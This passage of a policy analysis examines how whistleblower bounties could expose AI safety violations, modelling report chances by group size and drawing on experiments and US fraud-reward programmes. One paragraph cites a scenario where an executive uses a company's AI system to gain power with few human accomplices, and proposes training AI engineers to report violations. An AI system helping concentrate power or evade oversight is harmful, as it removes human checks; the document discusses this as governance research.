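The other number in the formula, n, is the number of people who know of the violation, not the size of the company or of the team that built the model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted the contributors that companies had publicly listed for three well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies define "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out many people who could report certain violations, such as data-centre staff and suppliers. If all 287 GPT-4 contributors knew of a violation and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of a claim would be 94%.

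But most contributors to a model would not know whether a particular safety test took place. The philosopher M Dentith, whom Hagen quotes, argues that people can take part in a conspiracy without knowing its aim, or even that it exists. In the earlier example of a company that skips its test for biological weapons, the engineers who trained the model might never think about the test. An evaluator who did not run it might assume that another team had.

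Suppose that 300 people worked on that model. Of these, 40 worked on its evaluation or release, 12 know that nobody ran the test, and 4 have access to records that would prove it. In this invented example, the number of potential claimants ranges from 4 to 300, depending on whom the designer counts.

| Who counts | People | Chance of a claim at 1% each | Chance of a claim at 3% each |
|---|---|---|---|
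| Everyone who worked on the model | 300 | 95% | Over 99% |
| Those who worked on evaluation or release | 40 | 33% | 70% |
| Those who know that nobody ran the test | 12 | 11% | 31% |
| Those who could prove it | 4 | 4% | 11% |

People who only suspect a violation may rarely report it, and a bounty gives them little extra reason to do so if they have no evidence. In at least 90% of Beri and Baker's cases, the whistleblower knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. This is only suggestive, because a vague tip is less likely to become a well-known case.

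It is therefore better to give each group its own p and multiply together each person's chance of staying silent. Suppose the four people with records each have a 5% chance of making a claim, the eight others who know each have a 1% chance, and the remaining 28 evaluation and release staff each have a 0.1% chance. The chance of at least one claim is then 1 − 0.95⁴ × 0.99⁸ × 0.999²⁸, or about 27%. The four people with records alone would give about 19%, and the 28 who can only suspect a violation add about 2 percentage points. Those 28 could add more if the regulator accepted incomplete reports and pieced them together.

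The count should also include people who took no part in the violation but could discover it. Dentith criticises Grimes's model because none of the three whistleblowers in it was a conspirator. Hagen thinks this criticism is slightly unfair, since all three worked inside the institutions they exposed, but agrees that Grimes counted the wrong people. At an AI company, someone who maintains the evaluation records might notice a missing test even if they had no say in the release.

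The scheme's rules can also reduce n. If it copied the chip-smuggling bill's exclusion for compliance and audit work, it would rule out some of the people most likely to have the records. Refusing to pay anyone who took part in the violation might rule out more, since between 20% and 33% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers were complicit in what they reported.

### Keeping the number small

A company that expects reports can limit who learns of a violation. Baker and colleagues, who study how countries could check one another's compliance with AI agreements, conclude that it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes would work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A violator could use a small group that it had vetted and kept under surveillance. If each person who knew had a 1% chance of reporting, cutting their number from 100 to 10 would lower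 the chance of a claim from 63% to 10%. If the company also chose people who were half as likely to report, the chance would be 5%. People chosen for their loyalty would probably also think alike, so their decisions would be less independent.

Reporting is also riskier when fewer people know. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) describes an employee who reports confidentially to an independent auditor, who investigates the company soon afterwards. If only a few employees had access to the relevant information, the investigation itself can reveal who probably reported. Each person's p may therefore fall along with n, even if nobody vets the group for loyalty. One remedy the paper considers builds on randomised response, a survey method in which chance determines some of the answers, so that no single answer exposes the respondent. An auditor could similarly investigate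 some companies that nobody had reported, so that a company under investigation could not be sure it had a whistleblower.

Some violations need many more people than others. Ross notes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments like Grimes's cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. Skipping a test is a good example, because only a few managers need to decide not to run it. A hidden data centre needs builders, suppliers and maintenance staff. A specialist in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chip manufacturer would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's design, because the change needs several layers of approval.

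*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* expects whistleblowers to expose mostly physical violations, such as undeclared chip clusters and chips diverted to secret sites. It also lists prohibited research, which a smaller group could do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise recommends secure channels, including anonymous ones, for reporting secret AI projects. The same bounty could work well against a secret data centre but poorly against a skipped test.

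Automation could reduce the number of people who know about almost any violation. Baker and colleagues warn that personnel-based checks will become less effective as AI systems take over engineering and research, though they expect companies will still need leaders, data-centre staff and people to oversee deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes an extreme case in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next AI system and begin to use it to gain power. A traditional coup, by contrast, needs many human conspirators, any of whom might refuse or talk. If AI agents did the work of the 100 engineers and only five people directed them, a 1% chance of each person reporting would give a 5% chance of a claim. Each of the five would need an 18% chance of reporting to restore the original 63%.

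One possible answer is to have AI systems report violations too. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and try to report them. A company could omit or remove this training, but whoever did so would be another person who knew. This gives some protection, though not much if that person is already one of the five.

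Regulators can also increase the number of people who know. They could require several named employees, some from outside the product team, to sign a statement that each required test had taken place. Managers who wanted to skip a test would then have to persuade all of them to sign a false statement, or explain to the regulator why signatures were missing. Baker and colleagues also propose letting employees confidentially view some of the claims their employer makes to inspectors, and giving them regular in-person meetings with inspectors. An evaluator who knew only that their team had not run the biological-weapons test could then discover that the company had told the regulator otherwise.

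## When more witnesses make each less likely to report, and when a reward reverses this

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ keeps each person's chance of reporting, p, the same however many others know. But an engineer who knows that eleven colleagues also know about a skipped safety test may assume that one of them will report it. If all twelve assume this, nobody reports. An award changes the decision because an engineer who leaves the report to a colleague lets that colleague collect the money.

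### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) gave this problem its standard form. Each of n people gains b if anyone reports, and everyone who reports loses c, which is smaller than b. For an insider, b might be the value of knowing that the public is safer, and c the expected harm from retaliation. Each person would report if sure that nobody else would, and stay silent if sure that somebody else would.

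Suppose that everyone stays silent with the same probability q. This is an equilibrium if nobody could do better by changing their own behaviour, so reporting and silence must have the same expected value. Reporting gives b − c for certain. Silence gives b if at least one of the other n − 1 people reports, which happens with probability 1 − qⁿ⁻¹. Setting the two equal gives:

b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

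The chance that nobody reports is qⁿ, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If the cost is half the benefit, the results are:

| People who know | Chance that each reports | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 7% | 54% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 50% |

As expected, each person is less likely to report in a larger group. More surprisingly, the last column shows that adding people also makes it less likely that anyone reports. People are indifferent between reporting and staying silent only if the probability that all the others stay silent is exactly c/b, whatever the size of the group. In a large group, counting one more person barely changes that probability, so the chance of no report is also about c/b. If the cost were 90% of the benefit, a group of 100 would produce a report only about 10% of the time.

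Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, points out that the game also has n other equilibria, in each of which one particular person always reports and the rest never do. These are better for the public because a report is certain. But twelve engineers would find it hard to meet and choose who will report their employer. A law could choose for them by giving a named employee a duty to report. *Whistleblowing* (Schmolke and Utikal, 2016) provides some laboratory support for this, finding that a simple command to report made people more likely to do so, as did rewards for reporting and fines for insiders who kept quiet. The drawback is that managers would know whom to pressure or hide information from.

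The model also assumes that someone who reports is still better off than if nobody had reported. That may be false for an employee with millions of dollars in equity at stake. If c is larger than b, the model predicts that nobody reports, whether two people know or 2,000 do.

### Adding an award

Suppose an award goes to one reporter, drawn at random from those who come forward. Let A be the award multiplied by the chance that the authority pays it, so a $300,000 award with a 20% chance of payment counts as $60,000. To isolate the effect of money, suppose also that nobody cares about the public benefit. The calculation that follows is simplified and does not estimate how people at a real company would behave.

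If each person reports with probability x, the chance that somebody wins the award is 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ. The n people are equally likely to be the winner, so each wins with probability [1 − (1 − x)ⁿ]/n. Dividing by x gives the chance of winning for someone who has reported. People are indifferent between reporting and silence when the expected award equals the cost:

A × [1 − (1 − x)ⁿ]/(nx) = c

If A is less than c, even a person with no rivals would lose by reporting, so nobody reports. If A is at least n times c, everyone reports, because the award covers the cost even when all n people enter the draw. Between these limits, solving for x gives the chance of at least one claim:

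| Award, discounted | 2 people know | 10 people know | 100 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than c | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5c | 89% | 63% | 59% |
| 2c | 100% | 84% | 80% |
| 3c | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| 10c | 100% | 100% | Over 99.9% |

With a modest award, a larger group still produces fewer claims, because people now expect rivals for the money and hold back. A large award nearly removes the effect of group size. At an award of 10c, about ten people in a group of 100 report on average, so it is very unlikely that nobody does.

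A small award can still matter to people who have some moral motive. In the earlier case, where the cost is half the public benefit, nobody would report just for an award worth half the cost. But adding that award raises the chance of a claim from 75% to 89% when two people know, and from 50% to about 66% when 100 do.

### What people do in experiments

*Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) is the closest test of these ideas. One player proposed how to divide a pot of money among a group. Only the proposer and one or two other players, the insiders, knew the size of the pot, and an insider could pay to reveal it. Insiders had a selfish reason to reveal a small pot, because uninformed players might otherwise reject a fair offer that looked stingy. Their only reason to reveal a large pot was altruism.

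Close to 60% of insiders reported when nobody else could, whether the pot was small or large. When a second insider could also report and the only motive was altruism, the share fell to 20%. If two insiders decide independently at that rate, the chance that at least one reports is 36%, so exposure was less likely than with a lone insider. Choo and colleagues saw no such fall when insiders stood to gain, and at 60% each, the same calculation gives an 84% chance of a report. An earlier version of the paper, *Whistleblowing and Diffusion of Responsibility*, notes that insiders with money at stake did not leave reporting to others even when they could have gained more that way.

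This is encouraging for a bounty, though the money in the experiment came from saving a deal rather than from an authority, and no participant risked a career.

The problem may be worst among people with strong evidence. Brink, Eller and Gan (2015), in *Reporting Fraud*, found that managers with strong evidence of fraud were more likely to report it if nobody else knew. When the evidence was weak, it made no difference whether others knew. Their analysis attributes the effect to managers feeling less personally responsible when others knew. At an AI company, the people with strong evidence would be the few who hold the test records, and they are the ones a regulator most needs to hear from.

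Maryland Smith Research (2019) describes a similar pattern in how people raise problems at work. Among 132 employees of a Fortune 500 electronics company, people were less willing to speak up about problems they saw as open secrets. Experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults gave the same result. It held after the researchers controlled for whether people felt safe and whether they expected speaking up to make a difference. People may therefore still wait for one another to report, even with legal protection and a responsive regulator.

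The classic bystander experiments provide little evidence about how a group behaves as a whole, as opposed to how each member behaves. In the one that Kopányi-Peuker describes, an assistant faked a seizure and each group contained only one real subject, so nobody could observe whether a group of real subjects would have failed to act.

In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had people play the game repeatedly in groups of 2 to 12. People volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But the chance that at least one person volunteered rose with group size, while the theory predicts that it falls.

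Kopányi-Peuker tested much larger groups, with 648 people who each made a single decision. Everyone in a group received €10 if anyone volunteered, and each volunteer paid €5 or €8. At the lower cost, 31% volunteered in groups of three, 20% in groups of 15 and 21% in a group of 103. For the largest group, the theory predicts less than 1%. Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer, but only 67% of the groups of three did at the lower cost and 41% at the higher cost. There was only one group of about 100 at each cost, but the individual rates are too far above the prediction for chance to be a plausible explanation.

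One reason may be that some people want to be the one who acts. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave all but one member of each group $10 and let them give up $1 or $4 to help the one left out. They estimate that 15–36% of people preferred to be the one who paid, even when someone else would have done it. At 15%, a group of 12 has an 86% chance of containing at least one such person. But losing a job costs far more than $4, and even small increases in cost made people less willing to help. When volunteers stayed anonymous, raising the cost from $1 to $4 cut the share who preferred to be the one who paid from 22% to 15%. It also raised the share who would not help even if nobody else could, from 21% to 40%.

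People may also pay less attention to group size when they think the work matters. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 people online to rate comments for hate speech. They then asked for a volunteer to rate another 30 comments, which would earn every member of the team a €0.90 bonus. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. A replication with 2,733 people had the same result.

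In a further experiment, the researchers told some workers that nobody would use the extra ratings. Among these workers, 72% volunteered in teams of 3 and 55% in teams of 30. Among workers who believed the ratings had a use, the share fell from 73% to 64%, which was not statistically significant. Hillenbrand and colleagues conclude that a purpose can override strategic thinking. They may be right, but the experiment had only 338 subjects across four conditions, and the difference between the 17-point and 9-point drops could easily be due to chance.

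The paper's other finding may matter more for AI companies. Workers who thought a teammate would probably volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, the opposite of what the volunteer's dilemma predicts. If insiders behave the same way, a regulator could encourage new claims by publicising past ones, even though each claim is also a reason to think somebody else will act. However, helping with a rating task carries no stigma, while reporting an employer may. Employees may feel less alone if they expect colleagues to report, but may stay loyal if they expect colleagues to do so.

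### Races to report

Even when someone in a group eventually volunteers, they may do so too late. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that would benefit all of them. Someone invested in about 84% of groups, but in roughly two-thirds of those they did so only in the final moments. A safety test has no visible clock, so an engineer who waits for colleagues to act could still be waiting when the model is released.

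A first-reporter rule, which pays only or mainly the first person to report, makes waiting risky. The best-known example of a race to report first comes from competition law. Cartels are hard to detect because everyone who knows of them is guilty, so authorities offer leniency to members who confess. In the United States, the first company to qualify can escape criminal prosecution, while later ones can usually get at most a lighter penalty. The economist Giancarlo Spagnolo has argued for also paying the first to confess, with money from the fines on the others.

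Leniency can reverse the effect of group size. Suppose an engineer helped falsify a test record and would lose $1 million in penalties and earnings if a colleague exposed it, but would get full immunity by reporting first. If one colleague knows and has a 5% chance of reporting, staying silent has an expected cost of $50,000. With 20 such colleagues, the expected cost is about $640,000, so each extra witness gives the engineer more reason to report sooner. An ordinary bounty is a weaker incentive because someone who reports too late only misses a payment.

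But the race to confess may never start. In simple models where everyone has the same information, there is one equilibrium in which all cartel members confess and another in which none do, because silence is safe when nobody expects anyone to talk. A race becomes more likely when members have private information about how close the authorities are to catching them, because each then has to worry that another has seen a warning sign and may confess first.

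Leniency would also do little under existing AI safety laws. SB 53 and the EU AI Act impose fines on companies, so most engineers have no personal penalty to escape. Leniency would matter more if employees had to sign statements about safety tests and were personally liable for false ones, because each would then have good reason to fear that another signer would report them.

### When few people know

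Small groups avoid some of these problems, since each member feels more responsible and has fewer rivals for an award. But an investigation can more easily identify who reported. And if only three people know that a test never happened, managers may not need to identify the reporter, because they can threaten all three before anyone reports.

Loyalty can also be stronger in a close team. Carnegie Mellon University describes a study of nearly 3,000 US federal employees who knew of wrongdoing by another government employee. People in more cohesive groups were less likely to report a member of their own group.

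In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel model a wrongdoer who can threaten to retaliate against a witness if the authorities intervene. If the authorities act on every report, and only on reports, any intervention proves that the witness talked. This makes the threat more effective, so the witness stays silent. The authorities can get more information by responding less predictably, so that an intervention reveals less about what the witness said.

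Suppose a regulator oversees ten AI developers and an insider at one of them reports a violation. If the regulator inspects only that company and two people there knew of the violation, each has a 50% chance of being the source. If the regulator also inspects four other companies at random, then judging from the inspection alone, there is only a one-in-five chance that anyone at a given company talked, or 10% for each of the two people. Managers who know that they skipped a test would be more suspicious than this. But few companies train frontier models, so a regulator could inspect all of them regularly, and then an inspection would reveal almost nothing about whether someone had reported.

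Field evidence suggests that such cover helps people speak up. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by phone (2,245 workers, according to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*). For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint didn't prove that the worker had made one. Reports of physical harassment rose from 1.5% to about 5.9%, and reports of sexual harassment from 1.8% to about 6.7%. In a later account under the same title, González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues report that removing information about workers' teams did not increase reporting. Hiding which small group a person belongs to may therefore reassure people less than giving everyone a credible way to deny having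 complained.

A bounty scheme can use only part of this method, because someone has to know whom to pay. A large payment soon after a fine could also expose the recipient. Paying through a lawyer, some time after the case ends, would reduce this risk. Beri and Baker recommend allowing anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform. Only 13% of the whistleblowers in their sample sought anonymity, but they think this figure is low mainly because they drew on famous cases.

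A bounty may itself reduce the number of witnesses. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan in which a manager who finds a defect must decide whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it. If the reward for reporting is very large, the manager tells nobody, and reports fall. The model isn't based on data, and managers at an AI company cannot hide a skipped test from the people who were supposed to run it. But they could restrict access to the records, so a large reward strengthens the case for requiring several signatures on each test.

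### Waiting for a second witness

An information escrow is another way to protect the first person to speak. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, proposed it mainly for sexual harassment, where people often attack the first accuser's credibility before anyone else comes forward. The accuser gives a confidential report to a trusted intermediary, who passes it to the authorities only after receiving a set number of other reports about the same person. Accusers don't know whether anyone has filed before them. This makes it harder to copy someone else's accusation, so two reports with matching details are more convincing.

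The disadvantage is that some true reports never leave the escrow. If each of the 12 people who know of the skipped test has a 1% chance of reporting directly, the chance of at least one report is 11%. If the escrow needs two reports before it releases either, each person must have about a 5% chance of filing to match that. At 10% each, the chance of a release would be 34%. In this example, the escrow is therefore worthwhile only if it makes each person more than about five times as likely to file. Ayres and Unkovic would let people who have filed in escrow switch to a direct complaint at any time, which limits the loss.

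Requiring several accusations can also make reports almost uninformative and leave abuse common. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, find this problem when the punishment for abuse is large compared with the gain. A potential abuser then has reason to limit the number of victims, so someone who has been abused will suspect that the others have nothing to report. This discourages victims from reporting, because each is more willing to report if others do. In *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020), the same problem arises when a court adds up accusations about different offences to decide whether the defendant committed at least one of them.

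A skipped safety test is different because all the witnesses know about the same event, so if one engineer has something to report, the others probably do too. The warning applies more to a regulator that combines a vague suspicion about a test with another about a data centre.

Witnesses to a skipped test may not need an escrow as much as victims of harassment do. An engineer who has the records can prove the violation alone, and an escrow would only delay the report while the model stayed on the market. Colleagues who know about the violation but cannot prove it would benefit more, since their accounts would support one another. A scheme could offer them an escrow with a short time limit, after which the intermediary would ask whether they wanted to report directly or withdraw. The scheme would also have to date each claim from the day it entered the escrow, so that people who used the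 escrow would not lose their place under a first-reporter rule.

### Who gets the money

The rule for dividing an award affects how many people come forward and what they bring. The False Claims Act strongly favours the first person to file a qui tam suit, because no other private person can then bring a related suit based on the same facts. The SEC can pay several whistleblowers in one case, but their combined share has the same limits as a single whistleblower's.

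Paying only the first reporter gives people the strongest reason to hurry, which suits a violation that could soon cause harm. But it also encourages them to file before they have gathered evidence. An engineer who learns that a colleague has already filed has no financial reason to hand over test records, even if the claim will fail without them.

Splitting the reward equally among everyone who reports gives each person the same expected value as the random draw in the earlier calculation. With two reporters and a $300,000 reward, each would get a certain $150,000 instead of a 50% chance of the whole amount. Most people would prefer the certain sum when they are risking their income, so a split might attract more reports than the calculation implies. But it would also reward latecomers who add nothing, since anyone who heard of an investigation could file a short report and take a share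 from the person who started it.

Paying each person for the evidence they add deals with both problems. The engineer with the records would still earn something after a colleague had filed, and a latecomer with nothing new would not. However, an insider would have to guess how an agency would value evidence it had not yet seen. Friends could also divide their evidence into several reports to collect several payments, so the scheme would need a limit on the total paid.

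A compromise is to guarantee most of the award to the first person whose report is good enough to open an investigation, and reserve the rest for people who add important evidence. A $300,000 award, for example, might be split into $200,000 and $100,000. If nobody earns the reserved part, it should go back to the fund, because giving it to the first reporter would reward them for persuading colleagues to stay silent.

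The reserve makes it less likely that anyone reports, because it shrinks the main award. In the earlier calculation, if reporting costs each person $100,000, cutting the main award from $300,000 to $200,000 lowers the chance that at least one of ten people claims it from 97% to 84%. This somewhat overstates the drop, because it ignores the chance of earning the reserved money. If one set of records can prove that a test was skipped, the first reporter should probably get nearly all the money. A large reserve makes more sense for a hidden data centre, where a supplier, an electrician and a member of the operations staff might each know only part of what a regulator has to prove.

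## What reward programmes for fraud have shown

An award can influence insiders only if they believe it will be paid. Records from US fraud programmes give some idea of how many whistleblowers collect awards, how long they wait and whether the payments reduce fraud. The table covers the four main programmes. US fiscal years end on 30 September.

| Programme | What it covers | Whistleblower's share | Minimum | Recent results |
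|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Securities violations | 10–30% of sanctions collected | Sanctions above $1 million | $158 million awarded to 65 people in fiscal 2026 |
| CFTC (Commodity Futures Trading Commission) | Derivatives and commodities violations | 10–30% of sanctions collected | Sanctions above $1 million | More than $580 million awarded since 2014 |
| IRS (the federal tax authority) | Unpaid tax | 15–30% of money collected | More than $2 million in dispute, with discretionary awards below that | $123.5 million in 105 awards in fiscal 2024 |
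| False Claims Act | Fraud against the government | 15–30% of the recovery | None | Settlements and judgments of more than $5.3 billion from qui tam suits in fiscal 2025 |

### A few people receive most of the money

To earn an SEC award, a whistleblower must volunteer original information before the agency asks for it, and the information must lead to a successful case. Once a case produces sanctions above $1 million, the SEC posts a notice and people can claim a share. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the significance of the information strongly affects the percentage awarded, and helping the investigators can raise it. Unreasonable delay or involvement in the misconduct can lower it, and in fiscal year 2025 the SEC cut eight awards for delay and four for involvement. If the maximum award would be $5 million or less and the whistleblower did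 nothing that would lower it, the SEC normally pays the full 30%.

Even a successful claimant may receive no money. In September 2025 the SEC granted an award to someone who had explained complicated transactions to its staff, identified key witnesses and documents, and saved the investigators a lot of time, but it paid nothing because it had not collected any money from the violator.

Most people who apply for an SEC whistleblower award are denied. In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and denied awards to 275, a success rate of about 15%. An insider with good documents should have better odds, because the denials include people whose information never reached the investigators or wasn't used in the case. But insiders cannot know in advance how much the agency will rely on what they send.

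The next table combines yearly figures from National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* with the number of people who received awards. Two people have sent the SEC thousands of tips a year, so the table also gives the approximate number of tips without theirs. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* gives that number for the first two years, and the SEC's report has enough detail to calculate it for the third.

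| Fiscal year | Tips | Tips without the two senders | People awarded | Total awarded | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | 11,000 | 68 | $600 million | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | 11,000 | 47 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | 15,000 | 48 | $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | Not available | 65 | $158 million | 348 |

The apparent jump in tips between 2023 and 2024 came entirely from two people. More importantly, enforcement actions fell by 56% over the four years while tips rose. Awards depend on how many cases the SEC decides to bring, as well as on the information whistleblowers supply. The SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, down from $4.9 billion in fiscal 2023. Awards may fall again because future ones will come partly from these smaller sanctions.

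Averages are also a poor guide to what a typical whistleblower receives. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) reports that three people received nearly 90% of the $88 million awarded by early August, in awards of $50 million, $20 million and $7 million. Fourteen people received less than $500,000 each. The headline is wrong about the average, which was above $3 million on the article's own figures, compared with $1.25 million the year before. But the article's main complaint is fair, since most awards were small. An AI engineer with $2 million in equity at stake would be unwise to count on an award as large as the top three.

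The CFTC's awards are even more uneven. The CFTC's *Whistleblower Award Determination* (2026) reports 73 awards worth more than $395 million between 2014 and the end of 2025. In fiscal 2025 the agency made only two awards, worth $4.6 million, according to Whistleblower Network News' *CFTC Whistleblower Awards See Significant Decline in FY2025*. The year before, it awarded $42 million. Tips fell by only 47, to 1,697, and the CFTC had $212 million in its award fund.

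In September 2026, the CFTC announced ten awards worth more than $150 million (National Law Review, *CFTC Final Rule Establishes 30% Presumption for Some Whistleblower Awards*, 2026). By late October, it had awarded more than $580 million since 2014 (A&O Shearman, *CFTC Adopts 30 Percent Presumption For Smaller Whistleblower Awards*, 2026), so those ten awards made up about a quarter of the total.

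Part of the reason is slow processing. On average, the CFTC has taken more than two and a half years from the deadline for claims to the final order granting an award, and whistleblowers can make a claim only after the enforcement case succeeds. The agency acknowledges that the delay could discourage people from reporting. Since 16 October 2026 it has presumed, as the SEC does, that a whistleblower should get 30% when the maximum award is no more than $5 million. It expects this to cover about 82% of successful claims and free its staff to work on larger ones. An AI scheme could adopt the same rule from the start, since a small office would waste time arguing over whether a $200,000 award should be $150,000.

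The Justice Department has added two programmes. In August 2024, its Criminal Division began a three-year pilot for reports of certain corporate crimes, including foreign bribery. It can pay up to 30% of the first $100 million that offenders forfeit and up to 5% of the next $400 million, but it does not have to pay anyone. In July 2025, the Antitrust Division began offering awards of 15–30% of criminal fines of at least $1 million. That programme relies on the US Postal Service's power to pay rewards, so it covers only crimes that affect the Postal Service. An AI regulator without its own power to pay might look for a similar partner, but the bounty could then cover only violations that fall within the partner's legal powers.

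### Waiting a decade for a tax award

The IRS has the clearest record of delay. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *FY 2024 at the IRS Whistleblower Office* reports that whistleblowers who received awards in fiscal 2024 had waited an average of 10.87 years after filing under the main programme, and 9.8 years for smaller cases.

The IRS's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025) explains why whistleblowers wait so long for awards. The IRS pays awards out of the money it collects, so it cannot pay until the taxpayer has run out of appeals and can no longer claim a refund. Before that, it has to investigate, and the taxpayer may then contest the bill in court or take years to pay it. If several whistleblowers contributed to one case, a dispute over one person's share can delay everyone's payment. The whistleblower office's own work accounted for only 1.09 years of the average wait under the main programme,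 so hiring more award staff would shorten the wait only slightly.

The IRS can shorten the wait for some awards by paying for a finished part of a large case before the rest is done. These early payments made up 89% of the money it awarded in fiscal 2024. It still had 31,852 open claims at the end of that year, 5.7% more than a year earlier.

Delay makes an award much less valuable to someone deciding whether to report. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $300,000 paid after 10.87 years is worth about $177,000 today. An insider who saw a 50% chance of payment would value the promise at about $88,000. That is less than the $100,000 that reporting cost each person in the earlier example, so nobody there would report for the award alone.

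IRS awards are as concentrated as the SEC's. The 21 awards under the main programme averaged about $5.7 million, while the 84 smaller ones averaged about $36,000. The programme easily pays for its awards. IRS (2026) figures show that whistleblower information has brought in more than $8 billion since 2007, while awards have cost a little over $1.4 billion. Some of that money might have come in anyway, but the awards would have cost more than they brought in only if the government would have collected more than 80% of it without whistleblowers.

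### Private lawsuits under the False Claims Act

A qui tam suit gives the whistleblower more control, though less than it first appears. Judge Willett (2026), in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, sets out the procedure:

1. The whistleblower files the suit in secret and gives it only to the government, which has at least 60 days to investigate.
2. The government decides whether to take over the case. If it declines, the whistleblower can pursue the case alone.
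3. The government can still join later if it shows good cause, and it can then ask the court to dismiss the suit over the whistleblower's objections.

The whistleblower receives 15–25% of the recovery if the government takes over the case and 25–30% if it does not. A defendant that loses must pay three times the government's loss, plus penalties, so even a modest fraud can produce a large award.

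Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits in fiscal 2025, up from 980 the year before, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments*. Settlements and judgments from these and earlier qui tam suits exceeded $5.3 billion. The year's total includes large judgments still on appeal, from which the government has collected nothing, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*. The largest is a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug company Janssen in a qui tam suit. Without it, the qui tam figure would be about $3.7 billion.

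Willett's ruling, issued on 13 November 2026, matters for AI because the case was about safety testing. Brook Jackson worked for Ventavia, a company that ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, and she sued over the trials' scientific integrity. The government first declined to take part, but later joined to end the suit, arguing that her claims had no merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would be costly to litigate. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of those claims and of her separate claim that Ventavia had retaliated against her.

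The same could happen to an engineer who sued an AI developer for falsely certifying a safety test to a government customer. If the government wanted the model in use quickly, it could ask a court to end the suit on policy grounds, and the *Jackson* ruling suggests that the court might well agree. A qui tam right therefore helps when a regulator is slow or short of staff, but helps much less when the government does not want the case brought.

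Defendants also argue that qui tam suits are unconstitutional. In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, became the first to strike down the Act's qui tam provisions. She held that a whistleblower who sues for the government exercises the power of a federal officer without having been properly appointed. A unanimous appeals court overturned her decision on 1 September 2026 (National Law Review, *The Battle Continues*, 2026). It reasoned that a whistleblower's role lasts for only one case, so it isn't a federal office. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that four other appeals courts had already found the provisions constitutional.

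The dispute continues because the Florida court must now consider two other arguments: that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, and that only the president can ensure that the laws are faithfully executed. The Janssen appeal raises similar questions. Mondaq's *The Third Circuit Joins The FCA Constitutionality Debate* reports that Judge Cindy Chung seemed more open to a narrower ruling that would affect only suits the government had declined to join. Such a ruling would remove the part of qui tam that is most useful when an agency fails to act. A programme in which the agency brings the case and pays for information avoids this constitutional problem, so it would be a safer basis for a new AI law.

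### More reports, better reports and less fraud

These totals don't show how much fraud would have gone unreported or unpunished without rewards. Advocates also tend to treat three effects as one. Rewards might increase the number of reports, improve their quality, or deter fraud, but evidence for one effect is not evidence for the others.

Counting tips is a poor way to measure even the first effect. Qui tam filings rose by about a third in fiscal 2025 although Congress had not changed the whistleblower's share, so something else must explain the increase. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that lawyers for whistleblowers attribute a surge of tips to AI.

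A better test compares people who could earn a reward with people who could not. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who revealed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed more of them than auditors or the SEC did. They revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, where qui tam suits are often possible because the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in other industries.

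This large gap appeared even though reporting fraud usually damaged an employee's career. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost significant responsibilities. But health care differs from other industries in ways that could also explain the gap. A nurse or billing clerk can compare an invoice with the treatment a patient received, while few people at a bank may see both sides of a false transaction. The sample also contains only frauds that came to light, so Dyck and colleagues provide good evidence that rewards influence who reveals a fraud, but weaker evidence about how many more frauds they expose.

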